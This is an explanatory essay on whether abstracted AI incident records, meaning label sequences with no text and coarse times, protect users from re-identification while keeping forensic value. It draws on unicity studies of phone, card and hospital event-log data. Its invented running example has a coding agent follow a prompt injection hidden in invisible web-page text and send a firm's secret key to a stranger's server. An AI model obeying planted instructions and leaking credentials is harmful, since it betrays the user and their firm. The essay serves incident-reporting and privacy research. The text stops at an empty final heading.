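# Privacy and forensic value in abstracted records of AI incidents

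## What is an abstracted incident record, and who might read it?

An abstracted incident record describes an AI system's failure using category names instead of text. Suppose an AI system leaks a customer's password. The company that runs it could keep everything the customer typed and the system wrote and did in reply. Or it could keep one line, such as "code request, file read, data sent outside", along with the month and the name of the product. The one-line version exposes much less of the customer's life and business, but it also gives an investigator much less evidence. Whether it protects the customer, and how much the investigator loses, depend on what the record includes and who can see it.

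### Sessions, transcripts and incidents

A session is one user's continuous use of an AI system, including anything the system does with tools, which are outside programs such as a web browser or a command line. Tools matter most for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose each step themselves. The transcript is the full text of the session: the user's prompts, the system's replies, the reasoning text that many models write before they act, and every tool call and its result. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) use "transcript" a little more narrowly, for the sequence of inputs and outputs, and "log" for any record that the use of an AI system generates, including timestamps and error codes.

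Nobody has settled what an AI incident is, but the usual starting point comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates actual harms, which are incidents, from potential dangers, which are hazards. The full definition, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare with its rivals, covers any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

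- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Under this definition, a leaked password is an incident if a thief uses it to empty an account, but only a hazard if the owner changes it in time. Other definitions are broader. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts "near harm" events, and the working definition in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses. The broader scope makes more sense for record-keeping, since nobody may know yet whether the thief will use the password when the record is made.

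### From transcript to label sequence

An invented example of the procedure uses twelve labels: code request, other request, file read, file changed, command run, test run, web page read, credential read, data sent outside, agent refuses, user approves, user objects. A programmer at a small accounting firm asks a coding agent to repair a script, and the session goes badly.

| Step | What the transcript contains | Label |
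|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to fix a script that fails when it uploads invoices | code request |
| 2 | The code of the script | file read |
| 3 | A help page for the upload service, with an instruction to AI agents in invisible text | web page read |
| 4 | A settings file that includes the firm's secret access key | credential read |
| 5 | A message with the key in it, and the address of a stranger's server | data sent outside |
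| 6 | An angry question from the programmer about what the agent just sent | user objects |

The invisible text is a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions where an agent will read them. The right-hand column is the label sequence. Real sequences are longer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* that agents took between 30 and 78 steps on average to fix a software bug, depending on the agent and its underlying model.

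Four operations turn the middle column into the right-hand one: cutting the transcript into steps, labelling each step, deleting the text, and making the times less precise.

Dividing a session into steps is less straightforward than it looks. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, treat one tool call together with its output as a step. Hu and colleagues use smaller steps, separating shell commands that an agent chains on one line and discarding those that only move between folders. Users' messages raise a different problem, which is how to label them. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 real sessions with coding assistants, sorts messages by what the user is doing (requesting, asserting, directing) and allows several labels per message, because programmers often do several things at once. For example, "stop,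 and put the old version back" is both an objection and a request, and a record with only one label per step would omit one of them.

Hu and colleagues label steps with fixed rules first, then use a language model where no rule fits. The rules label a command that only reads as retrieval, and use the file's path to determine whether the agent was reading source code, tests or documentation. A command that writes to an existing project file counts as a patch. The model reads the step's commands, the agent's reasoning and the definitions of the labels, then picks at most two labels. It was needed for 7.26 percent of steps overall, but the share ranged from under 1 percent for one agent configuration to 31 percent for another. Labelling cost less than 0.2 cents per session, but privacy might be an obstacle. A rule can run on the same machine as the agent, whereas a model hosted by another company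 has to receive the private text before anyone deletes it.

Rules work well on commands, which have a standard form, but less well on ordinary prose. Dubois and colleagues searched agents' messages for refusals using words such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and missed clear cases in which the model had declined in other words. Rules for a label like "user objects" can miss objections in the same way, but the label is still worth having because people notice things that monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

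A long sequence of labels seems likely to contain a few errors, and nobody can correct them once the transcript is gone. Badertdinov and Golubev used a rule-based parser to sort the tool calls in 143,209 coding-agent runs into ten kinds of operation. They then had six language models label 500 of the calls, and used a label as the reference when at least five models agreed on it. The parser matched the reference 82.4 percent of the time. If that rate held for every step and errors were independent, a six-label sequence would be entirely correct about 31 percent of the time (0.824 to the sixth power). The true figure is probably different, because the 500 calls were a stratified sample that doesn't represent everyday use, and the reference is itself a vote among models.

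What a record reveals also depends on the list of labels it uses. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) offers a taxonomy with three levels, made up of 10 actions, 46 subactions and 120 categories. Its validation supports comparisons between actions, but leaves the categories for further testing. Hu and colleagues chose their 18 labels to find out where agents waste money, so one label covers both checking which packages are on a machine and inspecting its environment variables. Programmers often keep secret keys in environment variables, so the most alarming step of a session could look the same as a routine check of a version number. The invented list includes "credential read" only because somebody thought about leaks in advance.

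Blurring the time is the easy part: 14:32 on 9 March becomes "March", and eleven minutes becomes "minutes".

### Why throw the text away?

The most obvious reason to abstract a record is that transcripts contain much that people would not want strangers to read. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which usually omit the most useful material, such as an agent's reasoning text or browser history, because it may be sensitive. A company unwilling to share a transcript might still share a record of six labels. Deleting names from a transcript protects people less, because the remaining text may still identify them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines this risk by prompting a language model to predict users' demographic traits from their ChatGPT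 conversations.

Labels also let people compare different systems. Hu and colleagues examined two agents, one that works through named tools and one that works through raw shell commands. Their transcripts look nothing alike until someone translates both into a common vocabulary. Counting how often agents across the industry read a credential and then send data outside requires such a vocabulary, even if privacy is not a concern.

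Ordinary monitoring software already produces something close to a label sequence. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for data about running programs, names each recorded call to a model by the type of operation and the model. An older version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires any tool that can capture prompts and replies to offer a way to turn capture off, and lists data privacy first among the reasons. Developers also reduce conversations for their own research. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) groups similar conversations into clusters and has a model describe each cluster without private details. The descriptions show how people use the system but do not record any particular session.

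### A proposal for reports without narrative

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a recommendation for reports of incidents in which somebody attacks or compromises an AI agent. To protect privacy, it proposes that standard reports contain no narrative text and consist of categories coarse enough for each one to hold a sufficient number of reports. The paper gathers the views of 23 experts through two editors, and its 25 authors, most of them security researchers, did not all endorse every part. The proposal is therefore a suggestion from inside the field rather than a consensus, and they have not tested it.

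Their example of such a scheme is VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, developed by the American telecoms company Verizon. Verizon's *VERIS Framework Enables the Sharing of Security Incident Data Across the Globe* recounts how it began as a set of data points for the company's Data Breach Investigations Report and grew into a format for sharing incident data between organisations. Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) describes how the state builds parts of VERIS into its own reporting standard to track trends. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mapping Methodology* summarises the four axes of a VERIS record: who acted, what they did, which assets they affected, and how. Each axis has a fixed list of values. The schema file *vcdb-merged.json* lists more than fifty varieties of hacking alone.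 It gives the victim's staff numbers in bands and requires only the year for the date of the incident.

VERIS is an odd model for reports without narrative, though, because it has a narrative field. A California state government page that reproduces the fields, *1.10 Incident Tracking and Reporting*, calls a short free-form account "still very useful for many reasons". The summary is supposed to be good enough for somebody else to work out the categories from it, and VERIS relies on a reminder to keep victims' identities out of records meant for Verizon's report. VERIS also doesn't record the order of events, though Verizon's notes to users list sequencing as a candidate feature for a future version 2.0. The invented session would become a few ticked boxes that wouldn't show whether the agent read the web page before or after the key. A label sequence keeps that order, which helps an investigator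 but also gives an outsider one more thing to match. The case for VERIS-style coarse categories therefore doesn't apply to label sequences without further argument.

Pustozerova and colleagues see a conflict in their own proposal. Categories have to be fine enough to capture the differences between incidents that matter. If they are too fine, rare combinations can identify somebody, or they can disappear from the published data, because methods for publishing statistics safely suppress small counts or obscure them with random noise. In VERIS, eleven values for staff size and roughly 250 country codes make more than 2,500 combinations, even before industry is included. An employer with over 100,000 staff in Luxembourg would share its combination with few others. A new kind of attack is also rare by definition when it first appears, which is when other companies would most like to hear about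 it. Pustozerova and colleagues don't specify how many reports count as "sufficient", but there is a separate literature on minimum group sizes.

### The record on file and the record on show

The paper that proposes reports without narrative also recommends that companies log nearly everything. Its table of elements to record includes full message histories, all reasoning text, the exact arguments of every tool call and even authentication tokens. These recommendations are compatible only if the record a company stores differs from the one it discloses, a distinction the paper makes. It suggests varying the detail according to whether a report is for public release, for reproducing the incident or for a court. Ezell and colleagues likewise separate what goes into an incident report from what developers should retain and give investigators on request. A company might therefore publish six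 labels and store the transcript with restricted access, perhaps at several levels. It might also keep only the six labels, in which case the evidence is permanently lost even though the public record looks the same.

Who reads the record matters just as much, because each reader arrives with different knowledge.

The developer's own staff may have billing records and server logs to match against the record, so a vague date such as "March" hides little from them. A regulator receives records from many companies and may have the power to ask for more. Other companies have a commercial interest in the records. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attack on published totals in which a rival files reports designed for the purpose and combines them with the public figures. If the published count of credential leaks at accounting firms is three and the rival filed two of them, it knows that someone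 else had one. Labels can also reveal whose product failed. Badertdinov and Golubev built profiles from eight measures of behaviour, leaving out tool names and success rates, and picked the right combination of model and software from 111 candidates 85.1 percent of the time. Those profiles average over many runs, and differences in the tasks may have made identification easier, so a single session would reveal less.

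The public includes the programmer's colleagues, who may remember that something went wrong one afternoon in March. Somebody may also steal the file. The thief would get the stored version, so careful wording in the published one wouldn't help. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker might provoke an incident solely to make the victim reveal secrets in the mandatory report.

These readers can harm the user in three ways. The first is singling out, which means isolating one record as belonging to one person without knowing who. Anybody with the file can do this if only one session in March has the sequence from the example. The second is naming the user, which also takes outside knowledge. A colleague who remembers the leaked key, for example, can find the matching row and identify the programmer. The third is learning more about the user, since the colleague can then connect everything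 else in the row to the programmer.

The other harm is that a reader can learn something sensitive about a known user without identifying that user's record. Suppose a client knows that the accounting firm reported an incident in March. The file holds four records from small accounting firms that month, and all four include "credential read, data sent outside". The client can't tell which record is the firm's, but knows that the firm leaked a credential.

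## How is the uniqueness of a trace measured, and does coarser data reduce it?

An outsider can single out a record only if no other record looks the same. Researchers usually measure uniqueness by unicity, the share of traces that become unique once an outsider knows a given number of their points. A point is one event, such as a visit to a particular shop on a particular day. Researchers have mostly studied uniqueness in phone and credit-card records, which list places and times, rather than in records of AI sessions.

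### Counting the matches

Unicity, written εₚ, is the share of people in a dataset who are identified by p points drawn at random from their own trace. A person counts as identified if no other trace in the dataset contains all p points. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) uses I for the set of known points and S(I) for the set of traces that contain them all, so a person is identified when |S(I)| = 1.

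Five invented people with three errands each are enough to try it by hand.

| Person | Errand 1 | Errand 2 | Errand 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | bakery, Monday | gym, Tuesday | clinic, Thursday |
| Ben | bakery, Monday | gym, Tuesday | cinema, Friday |
| Carla | bakery, Monday | gym, Wednesday | cinema, Friday |
| Dev | bakery, Tuesday | gym, Wednesday | clinic, Thursday |
| Eva | bakery, Tuesday | gym, Wednesday | cinema, Friday |

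Every errand appears in at least two rows, so one known point never identifies anybody and ε₁ is zero. With two points, there are three possible pairs per person, or fifteen in all. Ana's bakery and gym visits also fit Ben, but either of them combined with the clinic fits only her, so two of her three pairs identify her. Two of Dev's pairs identify him, and Ben, Carla and Eva have one such pair each. Seven of the fifteen pairs therefore identify someone, so ε₂ is 47 percent. All five people are unique on three points, so ε₃ is 100 percent.

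Without the days, Ana and Dev have the same trace, and so do Ben, Carla and Eva. Unicity drops to zero however many errands the outsider knows. Coarsening works perfectly here because five people with three errands each can't differ in many ways, but real traces are much longer.

In the unicity calculation, the outsider's known points come from the dataset itself, so they are never wrong and always match somebody. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019), a survey of attacks on location data, describes this as the attacker's best case and unlikely in practice. *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (2017) similarly notes that somebody who compares two separate datasets doesn't know in advance that a match exists. But the points are also drawn at random, so they mostly land on the places a person visits most often, which are the least informative, as de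 Montjoye and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody who looked for a person's unusual visits would need fewer points. Unicity is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a real attacker could do.

### Blurring places and times

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) made the measure well known. The study used fifteen months of phone data for 1.5 million people, with each person's location given by the hour and by the nearest antenna. Four points were enough to single out 95 percent of them. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* reports that two points were enough for about half.

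They then made the data coarser and found that uniqueness falls very slowly, approximately as the 1/10 power of the resolution. If the data become ten times coarser, for example because ten-hour windows replace one-hour windows, uniqueness is multiplied by 10^(−1/10), or about 0.79, so 95 percent becomes roughly 75 percent. Data a hundred times coarser would still leave about 60 percent of people unique. Halving uniqueness would take data 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times coarser, which for hourly records means windows of about six weeks. The rule is approximate and shouldn't be relied on that far from the data behind it, but it does explain why widening windows from an hour to a day reduces uniqueness less than one might hope.

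*There goes Wally* (2018) also reports that people's complete traces remain highly unique in coarser data. In its upper-bound case, the chance of a unique match stayed above 0.9 at spatial resolutions of up to 5 km, however coarse the times were.

The credit-card study by de Montjoye and colleagues is a harder test because its records were coarser from the start. It covered three months of purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops, and gave only the day of each purchase. Four purchases still singled out 90 percent of the customers. Knowing the approximate price as well raised unicity by 22 percent on average. With four points, 93 percent of women were unique, compared with 89 percent of men, and 93 percent of people with high incomes, compared with 88 percent of those with low incomes. The factor that best separated these groups was how people spread their visits across shops. A single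 unicity figure for a whole dataset can therefore understate the risk to people whose habits make them easier to identify.

One very coarse version of the card data combined 350 neighbouring shops into one area and fifteen days into one period, and sorted prices into broad bands (one ran from $5 to $16). Four points then identified fewer than 15 percent of people. Grouping 350 shops and fifteen days makes the data about 5,250 times coarser, so the 1/10 power from the phone study would predict a much smaller drop, from 90 percent to roughly 38 percent. The rule evidently doesn't transfer from phones to cards, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for AI sessions.

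However, an outsider who knew ten purchases instead of four could still identify more than 80 percent of the customers in the same coarse data. Coarsening the data raised the number of facts an attacker needs, and whether this protects anyone depends on who the attacker is. A stranger is unlikely to know ten of somebody's purchases to within a fortnight, but a husband or wife might.

Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, found even higher uniqueness in the movements of 100,000 people in Japan over 75 days. One point singled out about 13 percent of people, two points about 97 percent and three points almost everyone. Their dataset was far smaller than the one from 2013, which probably explains some of the difference. In a related test where the outsider knew the times only roughly, two points singled out between about 75 and 90 percent, depending on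 the width of the time window, and three points singled out at least about 94 percent at every width tested.

The publisher of the Japanese data had taken another precaution, replacing real coordinates and dates with relative ones. Mishra and colleagues recovered both. They compared the density of the traces with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, and Nagoya matched best. They then found five weekdays on which people behaved as if they had the day off, and these matched Japan's public holidays only if the data began on 15 September 2019. Activity also collapsed on the day that Typhoon Hagibis made landfall, which supported that start date. A file of incident records that says "day 27" instead of giving a date could have the same weakness if all its records count from the same day. A well-known outage of the AI system could help confirm the real dates, as the typhoon did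 here.

### Unique in the file or unique in the country

Ana is the only person in the table who went to the bakery on Monday, the gym on Tuesday and the clinic on Thursday. Suppose a neighbour who isn't in the table did the same. Ana is then unique in the sample but not in the population, and an outsider who finds her row can't be sure whether it is hers or the neighbour's.

This is the first objection to the credit-card study that Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018) raise in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*. (*Science* had published their comment in March 2016.) They consider the published risk an overestimate because the 1.1 million customers were probably only a fraction of the country's population, so some of those who looked unique would have had doubles outside the data. They add that even someone who is unique in the whole population is not identified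 until an attacker links the record to a source that contains names.

The principle is correct, but the size of the error has to be measured. Khaled El Emam, another critic of the study, estimated that unicity on four points would fall to about 1 percent in a dataset of some 20 million people. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested this in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of phone data from a million people. They measured unicity in random groups of increasing size. With three known points, it fell from 98 percent among 100,000 people to 93 percent among a million. With four points, it was still 98 percent among a million.

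Farzanehfar and colleagues also worked out why El Emam's figure was so low. His method assumes that everyone who isn't unique has exactly one double. If the sample contains a fifth of the population, a sampled person with a double will look unique about four times in five, because the double was left out. If α is the share of people who are truly unique, the share who look unique is α + 0.8 × (1 − α). In a sample of 200,000 people, 86 percent looked unique when two points were known. This gives α = 0.3, so the method predicts 30 percent uniqueness among a million people, whereas the measured value was about 70 percent. Farzanehfar and colleagues prove that the method always returns the lowest estimate compatible with the sample.

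Extending the curve to an entire country takes more assumptions. Let q be the chance that a random other person's trace contains the known points. If people's traces are independent, the chance that nobody else among N people matches is (1 − q)^(N−1). If q is one in ten million, the points would be unique 90 percent of the time among a million people, 14 percent of the time among 20 million, and almost never among 60 million. So unicity stays high in large datasets only if most combinations of points are much rarer than one in ten million.

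Farzanehfar and colleagues estimate that unicity is 93 percent for 60 million people and four points. Their statistical model is based on how active people are, when they use their phones and how they divide their time between places. They also derive a minimum that doesn't depend on this model. Unicity falls more slowly as the population grows, so a straight line that continues the slope measured near one million people must run below the true curve. At 60 million people, that line gives a minimum of 22 percent for four points and 87 percent for five.

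The gap between 22 and 93 percent is wide, and the model seems to overestimate a little. Its four-point estimate for 20 million people is about 99 percent, slightly above the 98 percent measured for one million, even though unicity can only fall as a dataset grows. With widely varied inputs, the model's lowest four-point result for 20 million people was 43 percent. All of these figures are far above 1 percent. De Montjoye is an author of this paper and of the two it defends, so the paper isn't an independent check, but the measured figures for up to a million people don't depend on a model.

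An attacker may also be able to judge how likely a particular match is to be right. In the 1990s, the researcher Latanya Sweeney identified the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, by his postcode, birth date and sex. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, estimate that Weld had a 58 percent chance of being unique on those three facts. They put Sweeney's chance of having the right record higher, at 77 percent, because a guess between two or three people is sometimes correct. If the record had also shown that he had five children, that chance would have been 99.8 percent.

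*Health Data in an Open World* (2017) points out that an attacker who already knows the target is in the sample needs the target to be unique only within that sample. This situation is likely with incident records. A client who knows that an accounting firm reported a leak in March can ignore the thousands of other firms whose agents behaved the same way but that reported nothing.

### Was there a better way to coarsen the card data?

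Sánchez and colleagues also object that the credit-card study used a poor method of anonymisation, so its results don't discredit anonymisation in general. The study blurred shops, dates and prices separately, using ranges fixed in advance. A fixed range may contain only one person, and blurring each column separately doesn't guarantee that rare combinations disappear. Their alternative is k-anonymity, which adjusts the ranges to the data until every record shares its identifying fields with at least k − 1 others. Nobody is then unique in those fields, and an attacker who knows all of them has at most a one in k chance of guessing the right record.

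Because the card data was confidential, *Supplementary Materials for "How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization"* (2015) used nearly four million records of hospital stays in California in 2009. The state office that released the records had masked some values, which the paper first replaced with plausible ones. Almost 75 percent of the records were unique for an attacker who knew all nine identifying fields. Grouping values into fixed ranges still left 51 records unique when each field had only two possible values. Requiring every record to match at least one other on those fields (k = 2) left none unique, and distorted the data less than fixed ranges that each covered an eighth of a field's span.

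de Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, reply that this is a textbook example with no resemblance to modern data, on which such methods fail. They have a point about the resemblance. A hospital record has nine fields, whereas a card customer may have dozens of purchases, and an attacker might know any of them. To hide such a customer, the data's owner has to find others whose entire purchase history can pass for the same one, and the ranges needed for that may be so wide that the data become useless. On the other hand, the critics are right that the card study didn't try anything better than fixed ranges. It can't support a claim about every possible way of coarsening.

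### From shops and antennas to labels

The card data covered 10,000 shops over about 90 days, or roughly 900,000 possible points. The invented list of labels for coding sessions has twelve entries, so it is much coarser than any data in the phone or card studies. Knowing that a session included "file read" would rule out hardly any coding sessions.

Unicity also treats a trace as a set of points, whose order matters only through their timestamps. In a sequence of labels, the same label can recur and order matters even without timestamps, so measuring unicity would first require defining a point. A point could be a label together with its position, such as "credential read at step 4". Twelve labels allow almost three million different six-step sequences, but agents would use far fewer because they tend to repeat the same patterns.

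The evidence is mixed on whether removing times makes traces less unique. *Spatio-Temporal Techniques for User Identification by means of GPS Mobility Data* (2015) reports that adding times makes location traces much easier to tell apart. But when Farzanehfar and colleagues shuffled each person's times and places separately, breaking the link between them, unicity barely changed. Precise places can be enough by themselves to identify a trace. In the Japanese data, about 68 percent of people had a unique combination of home and workplace, and adding one more regularly visited place raised this to 91 percent. A field that names a rare tool or a small customer's product might be similarly precise, unlike a label such as "web page read".

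The length of the trace matters too. Coarsening failed to protect the card data because an attacker could collect ten points, which is more than a six-step session contains. Phone and card traces were long because a code number linked months of one person's activity. Sánchez and colleagues consider it rash to include such a number in any release of sensitive data. A permanent user number in incident records would join a person's short sessions into one long trace, which could remove much of the protection that coarse labels provide.

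Some kinds of trace identify people well in small groups but badly in large ones. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, note that methods based on location have worked in large populations, while those based on writing style or phone apps have not. In their example, a method that is right 99 percent of the time among 100 people and 80 percent among 1,000 should be right only about 21 percent of the time among 10,000. A test on a few hundred AI sessions could therefore make label sequences look far more identifying than they are among a developer's millions of users. The test would better indicate the risk in a small file of reported incidents, if the attacker knows that the target is in it.

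## How identifying is a sequence of labels with no text and no exact times?

Hospitals, banks and local councils already keep records that resemble label sequences. These records, called event logs, break each case, such as a hospital stay or a loan application, into activities from a fixed list, usually with a time for each one. Researchers in a field called process mining use them to study how organisations work in practice, and some are public. Event logs are a better comparison for AI sessions than phone or card data, because many have fewer than thirty activities, whereas phone and card data cover thousands of antennas or shops.

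### Hospital stays without clock times

*Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining* (Nuñez von Voigt, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues, 2020) measured the unicity of twelve public logs about people, with events as the known points. One log covers 1,049 patients who came to a Dutch emergency room with suspected sepsis. It has 16 types of activity and an average of 14 events per stay.

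With exact times, four known events singled out every patient. With dates instead of times, four events singled out 31 percent of patients, and all of a patient's events singled out 70 percent. Without any times, activities and age group never singled out more than 9 percent, however many events the outsider knew. Most of the protection therefore came from removing the times. The result for exact times is slightly artificial because the log's publisher had shifted each patient's times at random, so an outsider who knew the real times couldn't have matched them directly.

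If the outsider also knew which department was responsible for the patient at each step, the maximum rose from 9 to about 37 percent. Naming the tool as well as the label at every step of an incident record might make re-identification easier in the same way.

Activities alone gave low unicity in the other logs too, except for two that have many different activities and cases of very different lengths. One log, which has few activities and records only the day of each event, had no unique cases even with its times included.

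However, the test behind the 9 percent figure did not take the order of events into account. It also counted a patient as unique only if nobody else's record contained the known events. Someone whose whole stay consisted of registration, triage and antibiotics would not count as unique if another patient's longer stay included the same three events. Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider who knew the order could single out more people.

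The same hospital log looks far more identifying when the order of activities is included. *Towards Quantifying Privacy in Process Mining* (Rafiei and van der Aalst, 2020) found 845 trace variants, or distinct sequences of activities, among what it counts as 1,050 patients. (*Releasing Differentially Private Event Logs Using Generative Models* (2025) reports 846.) There are 205 more patients than variants, so at least one variant and at most 205 were shared by two or more patients. The other 640 to 844 variants each belonged to a single patient. Between 61 and 80 percent of patients therefore had a sequence that nobody else shared, even without times, ages or departments.

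An outsider would need the patient's complete sequence to use this, and few people outside the hospital would have it. Rafiei and van der Aalst also tested partial knowledge. An outsider who knew three activities in the right order, not necessarily consecutive ones, had an average 18.8 percent chance of picking the right patient from those who matched. This average weights rare and common combinations equally, so the risk to a typical patient is probably lower.

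Their other log, of loan applications at a Dutch bank, is much less identifying. It has 10 activities and only 102 variants for 31,509 applications, so at most 101 applications (0.3 percent) can have a unique variant. A loan application follows a fixed procedure and has fewer than eight events on average. Coding agents choose their own steps and take more of them, so their sessions are probably more like hospital stays than loan applications.

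### How many labels make a session unique?

The number of typical label sequences grows quickly with length. A label with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a label with probability 1/2 carries one bit. If labels carry H bits on average, there are about 2^(nH) typical sequences of n labels.

If all twelve labels on the invented list were equally likely at every step, each would carry 3.58 bits. Some steps are easier to predict, such as when an agent runs the tests after changing a file, so suppose each label carries 1.5 bits, which is about as uncertain as a choice between three equally likely labels. Six labels then give 2⁹, or about 500, typical sequences. If a developer has a million six-label sessions, about 2,000 share each sequence. Twenty labels give 2³⁰, or about a billion, typical sequences, so a twenty-label session has a 99.9 percent chance of being unique among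 a million.

The 1.5-bit figure is an assumption and, judging by the event logs, may be too high. The loan log's 102 variants can carry at most 6.7 bits per application, or less than 0.9 bits per event. For the sepsis log, the same simple model matches the observed uniqueness at about 0.8 bits per event. The table shows how much the assumed figure matters for a million sessions.

| Average surprise per label | Sessions that share a typical six-label sequence | Sessions that share a typical twenty-label sequence | Length at which typical sequences outnumber sessions |
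|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 bits | about 36,000 | about 15 | 25 labels |
| 1.5 bits | about 2,000 | usually 1 | 14 labels |
| 3.58 bits (all labels equally likely) | usually 1 | 1 | 6 labels |

A typical six-label session thus shares its sequence with many others unless the labels are almost random, but a long agent session is likely to be unique. The lowest average session length among Hu and colleagues' coding agents is thirty labels. Even at 0.8 bits per label, a session of that length has about a 94 percent chance of being unique among a million. An agent would have to be very repetitive to change this. At 0.5 bits per label, about 30 of the million sessions would share each thirty-label sequence.

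Three of the model's assumptions are not quite true: that all sessions have the same length, that they are independent of each other, and that every typical sequence is equally common. Many users start from the same template or ask for the same routine repair, which makes some sequences far more common than the model predicts and others rarer.

At the labelling error rate that Badertdinov and Golubev found, only about 2 percent of twenty-label sequences would be entirely correct. Random errors make records look more distinctive, but they also make it harder for someone who knows what happened to find the right record. That person would have to look for near matches, and a near match is more likely than an exact match to be somebody else's session.

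### Rare labels and long lists

Averages are a poor guide to incidents, because incidents are unusual. In the running example of the leaked key, we can assign each label an invented probability, given the labels before it: 1/2 for the code request, 1/2 for the file read, 1/8 for the web page, 1/64 for the credential, 1/128 for sending data outside and 1/4 for the user's objection. Their product is 1 in 1,048,576. Although the session has only six labels, a million sessions would contain about one like it, rather than the 2,000 that an average would suggest.

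In a file of only credential leaks, though, every record includes "credential read" and "data sent outside", so those two labels no longer distinguish anyone. If the other probabilities stay the same, the remaining four labels have a combined probability of one in 128, so about four records in a file of 500 leaks would have the same labels. The labels alone therefore make the programmer much easier to pick out from the developer's complete logs than from a published list of similar incidents.

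A longer list of labels produces more rare combinations. Beugin and McDaniel (2024), in *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data*, studied the Topics API, which Google designed to replace the cookies that track people across websites. The browser sorts the sites a person visits into 469 topics and picks a top five each week. In a simulation with the browsing histories of 1,207 people in Germany, at least 93 percent had a top five that nobody else had that week. Only about 220 topics occurred in the data, but they allow about four billion different sets of five. Twelve labels would allow only 792, so at least a third of those people would have had the same set as someone else.

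But advertisers never see the whole top five. They get one topic for each of the last three weeks, and the browser replaces 5 percent of these with random ones. When Beugin and McDaniel tried to match the same person's visits to two websites from these topics alone, they succeeded for 2 percent of people after one weekly observation and 4 percent after three. Almost everybody was unique in the browser's own records, but the topics it shared were rarely enough to link a person's visits. This is a reason to publish less of the sequence in an incident record than the company stores.

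Fields that describe a whole case can also identify it without the sequence. One log that Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues examined holds 43,809 applications for European farm subsidies. Fields such as the payment, the local department and the number of land parcels made 84.5 percent of the applications unique without any event data. An incident record's coarse fields, such as the month, the product and the customer's industry, need the same scrutiny as its labels.

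### One user's sessions joined together

Phone logs give an idea of how much a permanent user number could reveal. In *Beyond Screen Time*, Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026) used data from an app that helps people cut down on distracting apps. The logs record which app somebody tried to open and when, but not what they did in it.

They split each person's log into an earlier and a later half. For each earlier half, a program ranked all the later halves by their similarity to it. The program compared how often people used each app, how often they moved from one particular app to another, and how likely they were to be active in each 45-minute slot.

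| Group | People | Right person ranked first, using apps, order and timing | Right person ranked first, using timing alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish teenagers | 243 | 22.2% | 18.5% | 0.4% |
| Young people in Germany | 262 | 21.8% | 13.7% | 0.4% |
| Users worldwide | 1,467 | 15.3% | 8.3% | 0.07% |

Timing alone accounted for most of the success in identifying the Danish teenagers, even though their school days follow much the same timetable. In the worldwide group, some of the timing signal probably comes from time zones, since the logs give everyone's times in universal time. Knowing the apps and their order added 4 to 8 percentage points. Schmitt and colleagues report no result without timing, so we can't tell from their study how well the apps and their order would identify people in a record with no timing information.

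The traces were also far longer than any session. Each half of a Danish teenager's log contained about 730 app openings on average, so the results are relevant to a file that links a user's sessions over weeks, but hardly at all to an isolated record of six labels. The program also only matched one half of a log to the other, so an outsider would need one of the halves to have a name attached to identify anyone.

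The institution that reviewed the German study decided no formal ethics vote was needed, partly because the data weren't suitable for identifying individuals. Schmitt and colleagues argue that reviewers should assess the risk of re-identification explicitly instead of assuming that data without content are safe. They add that the name of an app can itself be sensitive, because a dating app such as Grindr may reveal something about a user's sexuality. A label such as "medical question" could be similarly sensitive in a record of an AI session.

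A user number would make short sessions more identifying by linking them into one long record. At 0.8 bits per label, about 36,000 sessions in a million share each typical six-label sequence. Ten such sessions joined by a user number form a 60-label record. There are about 280 trillion typical sequences of that length, so the record would almost certainly be unique.

A code other than an account number can also link records. WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, contains no account names, but it includes a hash of each user's internet address, a scrambled version that stays the same as long as the address does. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses the hash, together with the user's country and state, to link conversations that may come from the same person, and treats the results for individual users with caution. The links are imperfect because people change addresses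 and sometimes share them, but they may still be enough for an outsider.

### What do we know about AI sessions themselves?

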